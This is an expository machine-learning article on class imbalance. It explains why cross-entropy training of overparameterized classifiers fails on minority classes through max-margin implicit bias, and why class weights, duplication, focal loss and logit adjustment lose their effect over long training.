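# Why cross-entropy training fails on minority classes in overparameterized models

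## Class imbalance, cross-entropy and models that fit every training example

A training set has class imbalance when some classes, called majority classes, have many more examples than others, called minority classes. For example, a bank's records contain far more honest transactions than fraudulent ones. The imbalance ratio is the number of examples in the largest class divided by the number in the smallest. Classifiers tend to do worse on minority classes. An overparameterized model, which has enough parameters to classify every training example correctly, can finish training with almost no training error on any class and still misclassify most new examples from the minority classes.

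Yuan (2026), in *Mini-batch Sampling Strategies for Long-Tailed Image Classification*, measured such a case. Yuan trained ResNet-32, a small image classifier with about 0.47 million parameters, on CIFAR-100-LT, a set of 10,847 small photographs in 100 classes. The largest class has 500 images and the smallest has 5. After 200 passes through the data with plain cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, the training loss was near zero. On a test set of 100 new images per class, accuracy was 66.7 percent for the 35 classes with more than 100 training images. For the 31 classes with 20 or fewer, it was 10.8 percent, averaged over three runs that ranged from 9.7 to 12.0.

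Some of that gap is unavoidable, since five pictures show less of what a class looks like than five hundred do, but scarcity does not account for all of it. In experiments for *Confusion-Aware Spectral Regularizer for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026), a vision transformer trained with cross-entropy on the same benchmark scored 68.20 percent on the large classes and 15.17 percent on the small ones. Adding one term to the loss, with no new images, raised the score on the small classes to 34.03 percent and lowered the score on the large classes by less than three points.

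Yuan reports training loss but not training accuracy. Mustapha, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics*, tracked accuracy on each class for small networks trained on 30 two-class tabular datasets. The networks reached 100 percent training accuracy on both classes, though later on the minority, and were generally less accurate on the minority class in the test data. The test sets can contain very few minority examples. The most imbalanced dataset has about 32 minority rows, which leaves about six for testing. In one clear exception, a dataset of network-intrusion records, the network recognised both classes on new data even though only about 22 of the 2,225 rows were in the minority class. The two classes in that dataset form well-separated clusters, so a high imbalance ratio is not enough to produce the failure.

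### Scores, softmax and cross-entropy

A linear classifier for c classes has one weight vector w_k and one offset b_k for each class k. An example is a list of d numbers, its features x, and class k receives the score

s_k = w_k · x + b_k

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score. Scores are also called logits, and many texts call the offset a bias term.

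The last layer of a neural classifier is usually linear. *Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) divides a network into two parts. The earlier layers turn an input x into a feature vector h(x), and a linear classifier then computes w_k · h(x) + b_k for each class k. By design, the earlier layers can transform the data as much as necessary, so the last layer only needs to compute a weighted sum. In ResNet-32, h(x) has 64 entries, so for 100 classes the last layer has 6,400 weights and 100 offsets. In an ordinary linear classifier the features are fixed, but here training changes h(x) and the weight vectors together.

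Softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, which serve as predicted probabilities:

p_k = exp(s_k) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_c))

The cross-entropy of an example whose true class is y is −log p_y, and the training loss is the average over all training examples.

An example has features (2, 1) and three possible classes. Dog has weight vector (1, 0) and offset 0, fox has (0, 1) and offset 0, and lynx has (−1, 1) and offset 1. The scores are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the animal is a dog, the loss is −log 0.665, or 0.41. If it is a lynx, the loss is 2.41.

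Suppose it is a dog. The prediction is already right, but the loss is not zero. Multiplying every weight and offset by five changes the scores to 10, 5 and 0, which leaves the prediction the same but lowers the loss to 0.007. Larger factors bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, but no finite scores make it exactly zero. "Zero loss" is shorthand for this limit.

The training loss is an average over examples, so each class counts in proportion to its size. Yuan writes the loss as a sum of per-class average losses, each weighted by the class's share of the training set. In CIFAR-100-LT, the largest class has a weight of 4.6 percent and the smallest 0.046 percent.

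These weights affect what a small average loss guarantees. If an example is misclassified, another class scores at least as high as the true one, so p_y is at most one half and the loss on that example is at least log 2, about 0.69. An average loss of 0.01 therefore allows errors on at most 1.4 percent of the training set, which is 156 images in CIFAR-100-LT. The 31 smallest classes together have only about 325 images, so a model could misclassify almost half of them and still have near-perfect training accuracy overall. The average loss would have to be below about 0.00006 to rule out any training errors.

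### Error on new examples

Population error is the probability of misclassifying a new example from the distribution that the training data came from. With several classes there is more than one way to add it up. The per-class error Err_y is the probability that the classifier gets a new example of class y wrong. Write π_y for the proportion of class y in the population. Then:

- overall error is the sum of π_y × Err_y over all classes
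- balanced error is the plain average of the per-class errors
- worst-class error is the largest of them, the measure that Mor and Carmon (2025), in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance*, use to compare training methods

Accuracy is one minus the corresponding error.

Suppose 1 percent of a population belongs to the minority class, and a classifier is tested on 10,000 new examples, 9,900 from the majority and 100 from the minority. A classifier that always predicts "majority" has an overall accuracy of 99 percent. Its error is 0 percent on the majority and 100 percent on the minority, so its balanced error, the average of the two, is 50 percent, no better than tossing a coin.

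A low overall error can require this kind of sacrifice even when the classifier is based on the exact data distribution. *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification* (Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué, 2026) works through the case of two bell-shaped (Gaussian) classes. The boundary with the lowest overall error lies closer to the minority class, and the shift grows with the logarithm of the imbalance ratio. The calculation below is for two classes whose centres are two standard deviations apart, with 99 majority examples for each minority one.

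| Rule | Majority error | Minority error | Overall error | Balanced error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "majority" | 0% | 100% | 1.00% | 50% |
| Boundary with the lowest overall error | 0.05% | 90.3% | 0.95% | 45.2% |
| Boundary halfway between the centres | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |

The second rule has the lowest possible overall error but misses nine in ten minority examples. This happens because the classes overlap and minority mistakes add little to overall error, not because of a lack of data or a fault in training.

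*Rethinking Noise-Robust Training for Frozen Vision Foundation Models* (2026) reports the same gap between measures in a real skin-lesion classifier, which had an overall accuracy of 68.1 percent but a balanced accuracy of 35.1 percent. It recognised no test examples from three of the rare diagnoses. The classifier was trained with Co-Teaching, which discards high-loss examples on the assumption that their labels are wrong, so this result doesn't show how plain cross-entropy behaves.

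Balanced error can also hide a failure on one class when there are many classes. In *Confusion-Aware Spectral Regularizer for Long-Tailed Recognition*, a transformer trained with a loss designed for imbalanced data had a balanced accuracy of 50.74 percent on CIFAR-100-LT. Its lowest accuracy on any class was 5 percent, compared with 90.91 percent on the training data.

### Overparameterization and linear separability

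A training set is linearly separable if some linear classifier gives every example's true class a strictly higher score than any other class. Separability depends heavily on the number of features. For example, if three points lie on a line at 0, 1 and 2, with the middle one in class A and the outer two in class B, no single threshold separates the classes. If a second feature places the points at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0), a horizontal line at height one half separates them.

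A linear model can fit all n training examples if their d-dimensional feature vectors are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), which requires d to be at least n. For each class k, a weight vector whose inner product is 1 with every example of class k and 0 with every other example is a solution to n linear equations in d unknowns. Linear independence guarantees that such a system has a solution for any right-hand side. With these weight vectors and offsets of zero, every training example scores 1 for its own class and 0 for all others.

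Independence normally holds when each example has some random variation of its own in every direction. It fails if, say, the same photograph appears twice under different labels. The argument doesn't depend on the labels, so the classifier would fit random ones just as well. Separating the classes doesn't always require as many features as examples. Two tight clusters far apart, for example, are separable in two dimensions however many points they contain.

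Counting parameters does not prove that a nonlinear network can fit a given training set. ResNet-32 has about 43 parameters for each image in CIFAR-100-LT, so it is overparameterized by the usual rule of thumb that parameters should far outnumber examples. However, its last layer receives only 64 features for 10,847 images, far too few for the algebra above to apply. To fit the training set, the earlier layers have to map the images to 64-dimensional features that a linear classifier can separate. The near-zero training loss is evidence that they largely do.

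If one linear classifier separates the data, so do infinitely many others, because slightly tilting its boundaries leaves every training example on the correct side. Scaling up the weights of any of these classifiers drives its loss toward zero, but they can classify new examples differently. Gradient descent converges toward the max-margin classifier, whose smallest margin over the training set is as large as possible.

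### Step and long-tailed benchmarks

Most experiments on imbalance start from a balanced dataset and delete part of it, in one of two patterns. In step imbalance, classes come in only two sizes. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) used four classes of MNIST handwritten digits and kept 100 images in two of them and 10 in the other two, an imbalance ratio of 10. This pattern suits theory because all majority classes are alike, and so are all minority classes.

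In long-tailed imbalance the sizes shrink by a constant factor from each class to the next. With c classes, a largest class of n_1 examples and an imbalance ratio r, class k keeps

n_k = n_1 × r^(−(k−1)/(c−1))

examples, rounded down. The suffix LT marks datasets of this kind. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images in each of its 100 classes, and at a ratio of 100 each class in CIFAR-100-LT is about 4.5 percent smaller than the one before, down to 5 images. The 35 largest classes end up with about 81 percent of the images and the 31 smallest with about 3 percent. CIFAR-10-LT runs from 5,000 images to 50 at the same ratio, as *Class-Specific Branch Attention for Mitigating Gradient Interference under Class Imbalance* (2026) records. Its rarest class thus has ten times as many examples as the rarest in CIFAR-100-LT, and results at equal ratios are not directly comparable.

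Reported accuracy also depends on whether the test set is balanced. Researchers usually leave it balanced, as *Fair Subset Selection across Overlapping Categories* (2026) does, so the reported test accuracy is balanced accuracy. *Balancing the Scales* (2025) instead shrinks each test class in the same proportion as its training class, so it reports overall accuracy under imbalance. This choice can change a result by many percentage points. Yuan's network scores 39.7 percent on the balanced test set, but about 60 percent when its accuracies on large, medium and small classes are weighted by their shares of the training data.

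Deleting images from a balanced dataset lets the experimenter control the class sizes, but the result may not resemble a naturally imbalanced collection. iNaturalist 2018 has 437,500 photographs of plants, animals and other organisms in 8,142 categories, and its imbalance reflects what people happened to photograph. The cross-entropy transformer trailed by 53 points on the small classes of CIFAR-100-LT but by only 10 on those of iNaturalist, at 68.66 percent against 58.82. The datasets differ in many ways besides the origin of their imbalance, especially in total size, so the comparison does not isolate a cause. However, it does show that the size of the gap on CIFAR-100-LT is a poor predictor of the gap on other data.

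## Why training loss stops tracking minority error

The classical explanation for poor accuracy on minority classes applies to models with far fewer parameters than training examples. Such a model's average training loss is close to its population loss, which is the average loss over the distribution the training data came from. Each class contributes to the population loss in proportion to its frequency. Where a rare class overlaps a common one, any classifier must get some examples wrong, and errors on the rare class add less to the average.

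Mor and Carmon describe an intuitive view of cross-entropy in which the training loss is a surrogate for population error. This view is correct for small models with plenty of data, and it explains why the usual remedies work on them, but Mor and Carmon argue that it fails for overparameterized models.

### The large-sample case

Suppose each example in the two overlapping classes from the previous section's table of error rates has a single feature x, and 1 percent of the population is in the minority class. The feature is normally distributed with variance 1 and has mean −1 in the majority class and +1 in the minority class.

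Let q be the fraction of examples at a given x that belong to the minority class. If a classifier gives the minority class probability p at that point, its expected cross-entropy there is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

This is lowest when p = q, so a model that can match q everywhere minimizes the population loss by predicting the true probabilities. It then chooses whichever class is more common at each x, which gives the lowest possible overall error.

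For these two classes, the log odds of the minority class are

log(q / (1 − q)) = 2x − log 99

The term 2x comes from the ratio of the two bell curves, and log 99 comes from having 99 majority examples for each minority one. A linear classifier can represent these log-odds exactly, and the imbalance affects only its offset. The odds are even at x = log(99)/2, or about 2.30. That threshold is 1.30 standard deviations above the minority mean, so the classifier misses 90 percent of minority examples. It is 3.30 standard deviations above the majority mean, so the classifier mislabels 0.05 percent of majority examples.

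Even at x = 1, the centre of the minority class, only about 7 percent of examples belong to that class, so the classifier makes the fewest mistakes by predicting "majority" there.

### Why class weights work in this case

Reweighting multiplies the loss on every minority example by a factor ω. The probability that minimizes the expected loss then changes from q to

ωq / (ωq + 1 − q)

which multiplies the odds of the minority class by ω. A factor of 99 cancels the log 99 in the log odds and moves the threshold to x = 0, where both classes have an error of about 16 percent. Among 10,000 new examples, the unweighted rule finds about 10 of the 100 minority examples and mislabels about 5 of the 9,900 majority ones. The weighted rule finds 84 minority examples but mislabels about 1,570 majority ones.

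Resampling affects the loss in the same way as weighting. Repeating each minority example 99 times changes the average loss just as a weight of 99 does, and discarding a majority example gives it a weight of zero. Sakho, Malherbe and Scornet (2026), in *Weighting-Based Strategies for Classification*, treat both as forms of weighting and point out that the weighted probability always rises with q, so weighting doesn't change which of two examples looks more likely to be in the minority class. With enough data and a sufficiently flexible model, weighting only moves the decision threshold. In the example, training without weights and choosing the minority class whenever its predicted probability exceeds 1 percent would give the same predictions.

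Weights can do more than this if the model is too simple to match q everywhere. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, describe a linear model fitted to data from a higher-order polynomial. The model has to be wrong somewhere, and the weights influence where. Sakho and colleagues found synthetic datasets on which decision trees of limited depth did better with weights, even after allowing for the choice of threshold.

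Whether weighting helps depends on how error is measured. Zhao and Thrampoulidis note that weights inversely proportional to class frequency are optimal for balanced error when the number of examples grows without limit and the set of possible classifiers is bounded. *Balancing the Scales* proves that weighted losses are not consistent for overall error, so minimizing them can leave that error higher than necessary even with unlimited data. In the example, the weighted rule predicts "minority" at x = 1, where 93 percent of the data belong to the majority.

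The frequency ratio is also the right weight only when data are plentiful. *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) shows that equalizing the two errors can require a larger weight when a model has about as many parameters as training examples but still can't fit them all.

### When the model can fit every class

Write L_k for the average loss on class k, which has n_k of the n training examples. The training loss is then

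L = (n_1/n) L_1 + … + (n_c/n) L_c

Reweighting multiplies each term by a positive factor ω_k. In the large-sample example, moving the threshold lowers the loss on one class and raises it on the other, so these factors determine which threshold minimizes the weighted loss.

On a linearly separable training set, scaling up any separating classifier sends every L_k toward zero at once, so no compromise is necessary. The weighted loss therefore has an infimum (greatest lower bound) of zero for any positive factors. Because no term can be negative, L_k is at most n/(ω_k n_k) times the weighted loss. Any training run that drives one weighted loss to zero therefore drives every L_k to zero, and with them all the other weighted losses.

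For example, suppose a training set contains only five examples from the two classes above. The majority examples lie at −2.1, −1.4, −0.9 and −0.3, and the one minority example lies at 0.8. Any threshold t between −0.3 and 0.8 fits them all. Let the minority score exceed the majority score by 200(x − t), and compare two thresholds:

| Threshold | Average training loss | Minority error on new examples | Majority error on new examples |
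|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 11.5% | 21.2% |
| 0.7 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 38.2% | 4.5% |

The losses are equal because each threshold is 0.1 away from the nearest training example, even though one classifier makes more than three times as many errors on the minority class as the other. Multiplying the minority loss by 99 raises the average loss at the threshold of 0.7 to about 4 × 10⁻⁸, but increasing the classifier's multiplier above 200 would shrink that loss too. Class weights can still affect the path that training takes, although Byrd and Lipton found that the weights' effect on networks faded as training went on.

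A large sample from these two classes would almost certainly not be separable in one dimension, since some minority examples would lie among the majority ones. With many features, even a sample from overlapping classes can be separable. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (Lyu, Zhou and Zhong, 2025) reports a simulation with 10,000 training examples, 4,000 features each, and 15 percent of the population in the minority class. The class centres were 3.5 standard deviations apart, so a boundary halfway between them would misclassify 4 percent of new examples. A linear classifier still classified every training example correctly.

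Lyu and colleagues prove that data of this kind has a critical ratio of examples to features. Below it, the probability that a linear classifier can fit every training example tends to one as the dataset grows. Training loss becomes less informative even before the ratio falls to this value, because scores on training examples differ more and more from scores on new examples as the ratio approaches it.

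### Discounting a class and failing to generalize to it

The population objective discounts minority classes whenever classes overlap. This doesn't imply that a classifier that fits the entire training set generalizes badly on those classes, though explanations of minority error often conflate the two claims.

The two explanations predict different training errors. The threshold at 2.30 misses about 90 percent of minority examples, both in a large training set and in new data. The tabular networks that Mustapha and colleagues trained, however, classify all their minority training examples correctly. If such a model fails on new minority examples, the cause must be something other than the low weight of that class in the average loss.

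Minority error can also be high when minimizing the population loss doesn't require sacrificing minority accuracy. In Mor and Carmon's model, each class is a Gaussian cloud in d dimensions. The noise in each feature has variance 1/d, and the class centres are at right angles, each with squared length s/√d, where s is the strength of that class's signal. With s = 1 and 100,000 features, as in their simulations, two centres are about 25 standard deviations apart. A classifier that used the true centres would almost never make a mistake, even with hundreds of majority examples for each minority one. Yet in the high-dimensional limit, cross-entropy training without offsets reaches a classifier whose worst-class error can be arbitrarily close to 50 percent if another class is large enough.

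In that model, both good and bad classifiers fit the training data. Why training ends at a bad one depends on which of these classifiers gradient descent favors and on what the resulting classifier learns from the majority examples, not only on the class's low frequency.

Researchers had noticed the difference in networks before this theory existed. *Identifying and Compensating for Feature Deviation in Imbalanced Deep Learning* (2020) reports that convolutional networks over-fit minority classes, whereas traditional algorithms often under-fit them.

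### Networks that stop short of zero loss

One objection is that no finite training run reaches zero loss, and many end well before the model classifies every training example correctly. This can happen because regularization limits how closely the model can fit its data, or because training stops early.

Which explanation applies then depends on the minority class's training error. The generalization gap is the amount by which error on new minority examples exceeds this training error. A compromise between classes can account for the training error but not for the gap.

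Sagawa and colleagues (2019) measured both parts in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They grouped the examples in three datasets by correct label and one other attribute. In Waterbirds, which has 4,795 training photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, the smallest group is 56 waterbirds on land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled by hair colour, it is blond men. In MultiNLI, where the task is to decide how two sentences are logically related, it is entailments that contain a negation.

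They trained each network in two ways: minimizing the ordinary average loss, and minimizing the average loss of whichever group currently had the highest. They also varied how closely the networks could fit the data, by stopping early or adding a strong penalty on large weights. The table gives the error on the worst-performing group.

| Dataset | Training | Average loss: training error | Average loss: error on new examples | Worst-group loss: error on new examples |
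|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | To convergence | 0.0% | 40.0% | 23.1% |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 64.3% | 78.7% | 15.4% |
| Waterbirds | Stopped early | 92.9% | 93.3% | 14.0% |
| CelebA | To convergence | 0.1% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| CelebA | Strong penalty | 59.6% | 62.2% | 13.3% |
| CelebA | Stopped early | 85.8% | 75.0% | 11.7% |
| MultiNLI | To convergence | 0.1% | 34.3% | 33.6% |
| MultiNLI | Stopped early | 21.4% | 34.0% | 22.3% |

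In the networks trained to convergence, almost all of the worst-group error is generalization gap. The penalized and early-stopped image networks fit the classical explanation much better, because training on the average loss sacrificed the worst group even within the training set, and replacing that loss with the worst-group loss removed most of the error. Error on new examples can't distinguish the two causes. On MultiNLI, it was about 34 percent with or without early stopping, but with early stopping more than half of it was already present in training.

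Changing the loss made almost no difference to the converged networks on CelebA and MultiNLI, as expected if both losses can reach zero together, but it cut the error on Waterbirds by 17 points. Two losses with the same limit can therefore produce different classifiers after a finite training run. Because the groups are not classes, the size of these errors is weak evidence about ordinary class imbalance. A waterbird on land, for example, is hard to classify partly because the background is misleading. The division into training error and gap still applies to both groups and classes.

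Stopping short of a perfect fit also doesn't remove the gap entirely. In the penalized Waterbirds network trained to minimize the worst-group loss, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on new examples than on training examples for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower for the largest.

High training error on a minority class can also mean that the network hasn't finished fitting it. In *Procrustean Training for Imbalanced Deep Learning*, Ye, Zhan and Chao (2021) trained ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10-LT. Early on, the network assigned most training images from the smallest class to majority classes. After 200 passes through the data, it classified nearly all of those images correctly, so minimizing the loss did not require the early errors.

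Comparing optimizers can help to identify slow fitting. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) found that gradient descent reduces the loss on infrequent words more slowly than the loss on frequent ones. Adam, which adjusts the step size for each parameter separately, was less affected. Switching optimizers doesn't change the loss function or its minimum, so if the loss on rare words falls faster with Adam, that suggests slow fitting under gradient descent rather than a trade-off between frequent and rare words.

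## Which zero-loss classifier gradient descent reaches, and why class weights fade

On the five training points compared above, gradient descent converges to a threshold of 0.25, rather than −0.2 or 0.7. This is halfway between the rightmost majority example at −0.3 and the minority example at 0.8, and any positive class weights lead to the same threshold. That threshold misclassifies 23 percent of new minority examples and 11 percent of new majority ones. Cross-entropy has no term for the distance to the boundary, so the halfway point results from the training algorithm. An algorithm's tendency to reach one solution among many with equal loss is called its implicit bias.

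### How an exponential tail leads to the largest margin

With two classes, only the difference v between their weight vectors affects the prediction. If z_i denotes the features of example i, with all signs reversed when the example belongs to the second class, then the score gap m_i = v · z_i is the amount by which the correct class's score exceeds the other's. The margin is this gap divided by the length of v. An offset acts as the weight on an extra feature that always equals 1.

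The cross-entropy of one example is log(1 + exp(−m)). For large m this is close to exp(−m), and at m = 5 the two differ by only 0.3 percent. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proved that gradient descent on any smooth, decreasing loss with such an exponential tail leads to the max-margin classifier from any starting point, if the steps are small enough. The argument is easiest to follow for the loss exp(−m).

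Each step of gradient descent adds to v a small multiple of

exp(−m_1) z_1 + … + exp(−m_n) z_n

If some vector u separates the data, then u · z_i is positive for every example, so the inner product of u with this sum is also positive. The sum is therefore never zero, and training never stops at a finite v. The weights grow without limit, and all the score gaps grow with them.

As the weights grow, the examples closest to the boundary dominate the sum. For two examples with margins of 0.1 and 0.2, the factors are exp(−1) and exp(−2) when v has length 10, so the closer example counts 2.7 times as much. When v has length 100, the factors are exp(−10) and exp(−20), and the closer example counts 22,000 times as much. In the long run, only the examples with the smallest margin, called support vectors, still move the weights.

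The direction of v is then a combination of support vectors, and this is enough to show that its margin is the largest possible. Scale the limiting vector so that its smallest score gap is 1, and call it v̂. It is a sum of terms α_i z_i, where no α_i is negative and α_i is positive only for examples whose gap is exactly 1. Let v′ be any other vector that gives every example a gap of at least 1. Then

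v̂ · v′ = Σ α_i (z_i · v′) ≥ Σ α_i = Σ α_i (z_i · v̂) = |v̂|²

The inner product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths, so v′ must be at least as long as v̂. Therefore no vector shorter than v̂ achieves the same score gaps, and no other direction has a larger margin.

Let t be the number of steps multiplied by the step size. By the same reasoning, the smallest gap g grows at a rate proportional to exp(−g), so exp(g) grows in proportion to t and g grows as log t. The training loss falls roughly as 1/t. Soudry and colleagues show that v(t) equals v̂ log t plus a remainder that stays bounded for almost all datasets.

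### The margin problem for several classes

With c classes, the cross-entropy of a well-classified example is close to the sum of exp(−gap) over its c − 1 rival classes, and the same argument applies to every pair of classes. For almost all separable datasets, the weight vectors converge in direction to the solution of the following problem:

minimize |w_1|² + … + |w_c|²

subject to (w_{y_i} − w_k) · x_i ≥ 1 for every training example i and every class k other than its own class y_i

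Finding the shortest weights that keep every gap at least 1 is equivalent to fixing the length of the weights and maximizing the smallest gap. Class size does not appear in the problem, so a majority class's larger size affects the solution only through the constraints that its extra examples add.

Mor and Carmon give the version for a classifier with trained offsets. The constraints then apply to the scores with offsets included, and the quantity to minimize gains a term ρ(b_1² + … + b_c²). ρ depends on the step sizes for weights and offsets, and is 1 when the two step sizes are equal.

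The connection between such losses and margins is older than the result on gradient descent. In 2003, Rosset, Zhu and Hastie, in *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions*, studied classifiers trained with an explicit penalty on the size of the weights. They proved that as the penalty shrinks to zero, the best classifier converges in direction to the one with the largest margin, for two classes or more. Their condition on a two-class loss C(m) is that the ratio

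C((1 − ε)m) / C(m)

grows without limit as m increases, for every ε between 0 and 1. For exp(−m) the ratio is exp(εm), so the condition holds. Soudry and colleagues showed that gradient descent reaches the same classifier with no penalty at all.

### Loss on new examples

Suppose v̂ misclassifies a new minority example with a score gap of −0.3, on a scale where the smallest gap in the training set is 1. As training continues, both gaps grow in magnitude in proportion to log t. At t = 1,000, the training loss is about 0.001 and the loss on the new example is 2.2. At t = 1,000,000, the training loss is about 0.000001 and the loss on the new example is 4.2. The decision boundary has not moved, but the classifier now assigns a higher probability to the same wrong class.

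Soudry and colleagues observed both trends in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on held-out validation images. CIFAR-10 is the balanced ten-class dataset from which CIFAR-10-LT comes.

| Passes through the data | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
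| 4,000 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The validation loss more than doubled while the validation error fell, so a rising loss on new examples does not prove that the classifier is getting worse. It also means that, on imbalanced data, the average loss on new minority examples depends heavily on how long training lasts, and comparing this loss between two runs is a poor way to tell which run classifies more of those examples correctly.

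### Why class weights drop out

With a class weight ω, the loss exp(−m) becomes

ω exp(−m) = exp(−(m − log ω))

A weight of 100 therefore has the same effect as subtracting log 100, or about 4.6, from the score gap. This change is large when m is 2 but negligible when m is 1,000. In the earlier comparison of margins 0.1 and 0.2, if the more distant example has a weight of 100, it contributes about 37 times as much as the closer one when v has length 10, but less than 1/200 as much when v has length 100.

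An idealized case has an exact solution. The training set has 5 minority and 500 majority examples, all of length 1 and at right angles to each other. Random vectors with very many features come close to this, although small overlaps add up if many examples share a direction. The classifier has no offset, and v starts at zero.

Every step adds multiples of the training examples, so v is always a sum of terms a_i z_i. Because the examples are at right angles, the score gap of example i is simply its own coefficient a_i. Under the loss ω exp(−a), the coefficient grows at the rate

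a′ = ω exp(−a)

so exp(a) grows at the constant rate ω. Since a starts at zero,

a = log(1 + ωt)

Weighting by inverse frequency gives ω = 100 for the minority examples and ω = 1 for the majority ones.

| Training time t | Minority coefficient | Majority coefficient | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.095 | 0.0010 | 95 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 0.69 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 | 11.5 | 6.9 | 1.67 |
| 1,000,000 | 18.4 | 13.8 | 1.33 |

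At first, the ratio of the two coefficients nearly equals the ratio of the class weights. Later, the difference between the coefficients settles at 4.6 while both keep growing, so their ratio falls toward 1. Only this ratio affects the direction of v and hence the predictions. Without class weights, all 505 coefficients are equal throughout, and v points in the max-margin direction from the first step. Class weights only delay v's convergence to that direction.

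The effect of class weights can take a very long time to fade. In this example, the ratio is close to 1 + log 100 / log t, so it comes within 1 percent of its limit only when t is about 10²⁰⁰. The weights therefore still have some effect at the end of any weighted run of practical length.

### Duplicated examples, focal loss and shifted scores

Several other treatments for imbalance also lose their effect in the limit. The simplest is oversampling by duplication. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) point out in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* that duplicating examples leaves the max-margin classifier unchanged. A copy is the same point as the original, so it only repeats a constraint already in the margin problem. Altered copies, such as cropped or mirrored images, are new points and can change the classifier. Discarding majority examples can also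 change it, because that removes constraints.

Focal loss multiplies cross-entropy by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the predicted probability of the true class and γ is a positive constant, often 2. Its purpose is to reduce the influence of examples that the classifier already gets right. With two classes and a large score gap, 1 − p and −log p are both close to exp(−m), so the focal loss is close to

exp(−(1 + γ)m)

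This tail is steeper but still exponential. Changing the constant in the exponent is equivalent to rescaling all the features by the same factor, which leaves the max-margin direction unchanged. The focal loss also meets the other conditions of Soudry and colleagues' theorem, which doesn't require the loss to be convex, so in the limit it leads to the same linear classifier as cross-entropy.

A third treatment adds a constant to each class's score inside the training loss, usually a larger one for larger classes. A minority example then has a low loss only if its own class's score exceeds the majority class's by more than the difference between their constants. If the constants are the logarithms of the class sizes, a minority example in the set of 505 has its score gap reduced by log(500/5), or 4.6, the same shift that a weight of 100 produces. Each majority example's gap increases by 4.6,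 as if it had a weight of one hundredth. Neither change matters once the gaps are large, and Mor and Carmon state that this loss has the same limit as ordinary cross-entropy.

When the classifier has trainable offsets, adding a constant to a score is the same as adding it to the offset. Training with the modified loss is therefore equivalent to training with ordinary cross-entropy from different starting offsets, and the limiting direction does not depend on the starting point. Changing the offsets after training is a separate method, because no further training cancels the change.

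### Experiments and proofs on reweighting

The first evidence that class weights fade came from experiments on neural networks. Byrd and Lipton trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 training images of each and 17 class-weight ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. For each ratio, they trained from nine random starting points for 1,000 passes through the data. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. By the end, that number had no clear relationship to the weights.

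Networks trained with different weights also tended to give individual images the same label. When the nine runs at each weighting voted on a test image's label, an average of 82 percent of the 17 weightings agreed. Among runs that differed only in their random start, agreement averaged 78 percent. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because voting removes some of the random variation from the first, but they show no sign that the weights still mattered.

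This experiment used classes of the same size, so it tested the effect of weights but not the treatment of a minority class. In another experiment, Byrd and Lipton removed part of one class and reduced the weight of the other by the same factor. The networks labelled more test images as the larger class, and the weights did not restore the balance.

The effect of class weights could take a long time to fade. BERT, a language model that practitioners usually fine-tune for three or four passes through the data, needed more than 100 before its predictions settled under the more extreme class weights. Some of the effect also survived in two cases. The first was training with an L2 penalty, which adds the squared size of the network's parameters to the loss. The penalty keeps the score gaps finite, so the shift of log ω does not become negligible. The second was a residual network with batch normalization,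 which rescales the values passing between layers. The effect was still present in this network after 1,000 passes and disappeared when Byrd and Lipton removed the normalization, but they could not identify the mechanism.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) proved in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* that, for linear models with any weights between two positive bounds, the distance to the max-margin direction is at most a constant divided by log t. The class weights affect only the constant, which is smaller when the weights resemble the coefficients α_i of the support vectors, so well-chosen weights can speed up convergence. In the set of 505 examples at right angles, those coefficients are all equal, so equal weights match them best.

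The result for fixed weights does not rule out that a method could succeed by adjusting the weights during training. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends the result to changing weights, including those of the worst-group loss that Sagawa and colleagues used. ERM, or empirical risk minimization, is ordinary training on the average loss. For a linear model with linearly independent examples, the paper proves that if the training loss approaches zero, no weight shrinks toward zero, and the model's direction settles, then that direction is the max-margin one. If the weights settle at positive values and the steps are small, the loss will approach zero and the direction will settle.

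A related result holds for squared loss. In an experiment with six MNIST images, five of the digit 0 and one of the digit 1, ordinary training, fixed weights and the worst-group loss all ended at the same linear model. The reason, which differs from the one for cross-entropy, is that every update is a combination of the training examples, and only one such combination fits all the labels exactly. With a small L2 penalty, the three models still matched. A penalty 100 times as large made them differ but also prevented the training loss from reaching zero.

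### Losses with polynomial tails

All of these results rely on the exponential tail. Suppose instead that the loss at large score gaps is 1/m. A weight ω then gives

ω/m = 1/(m/ω)

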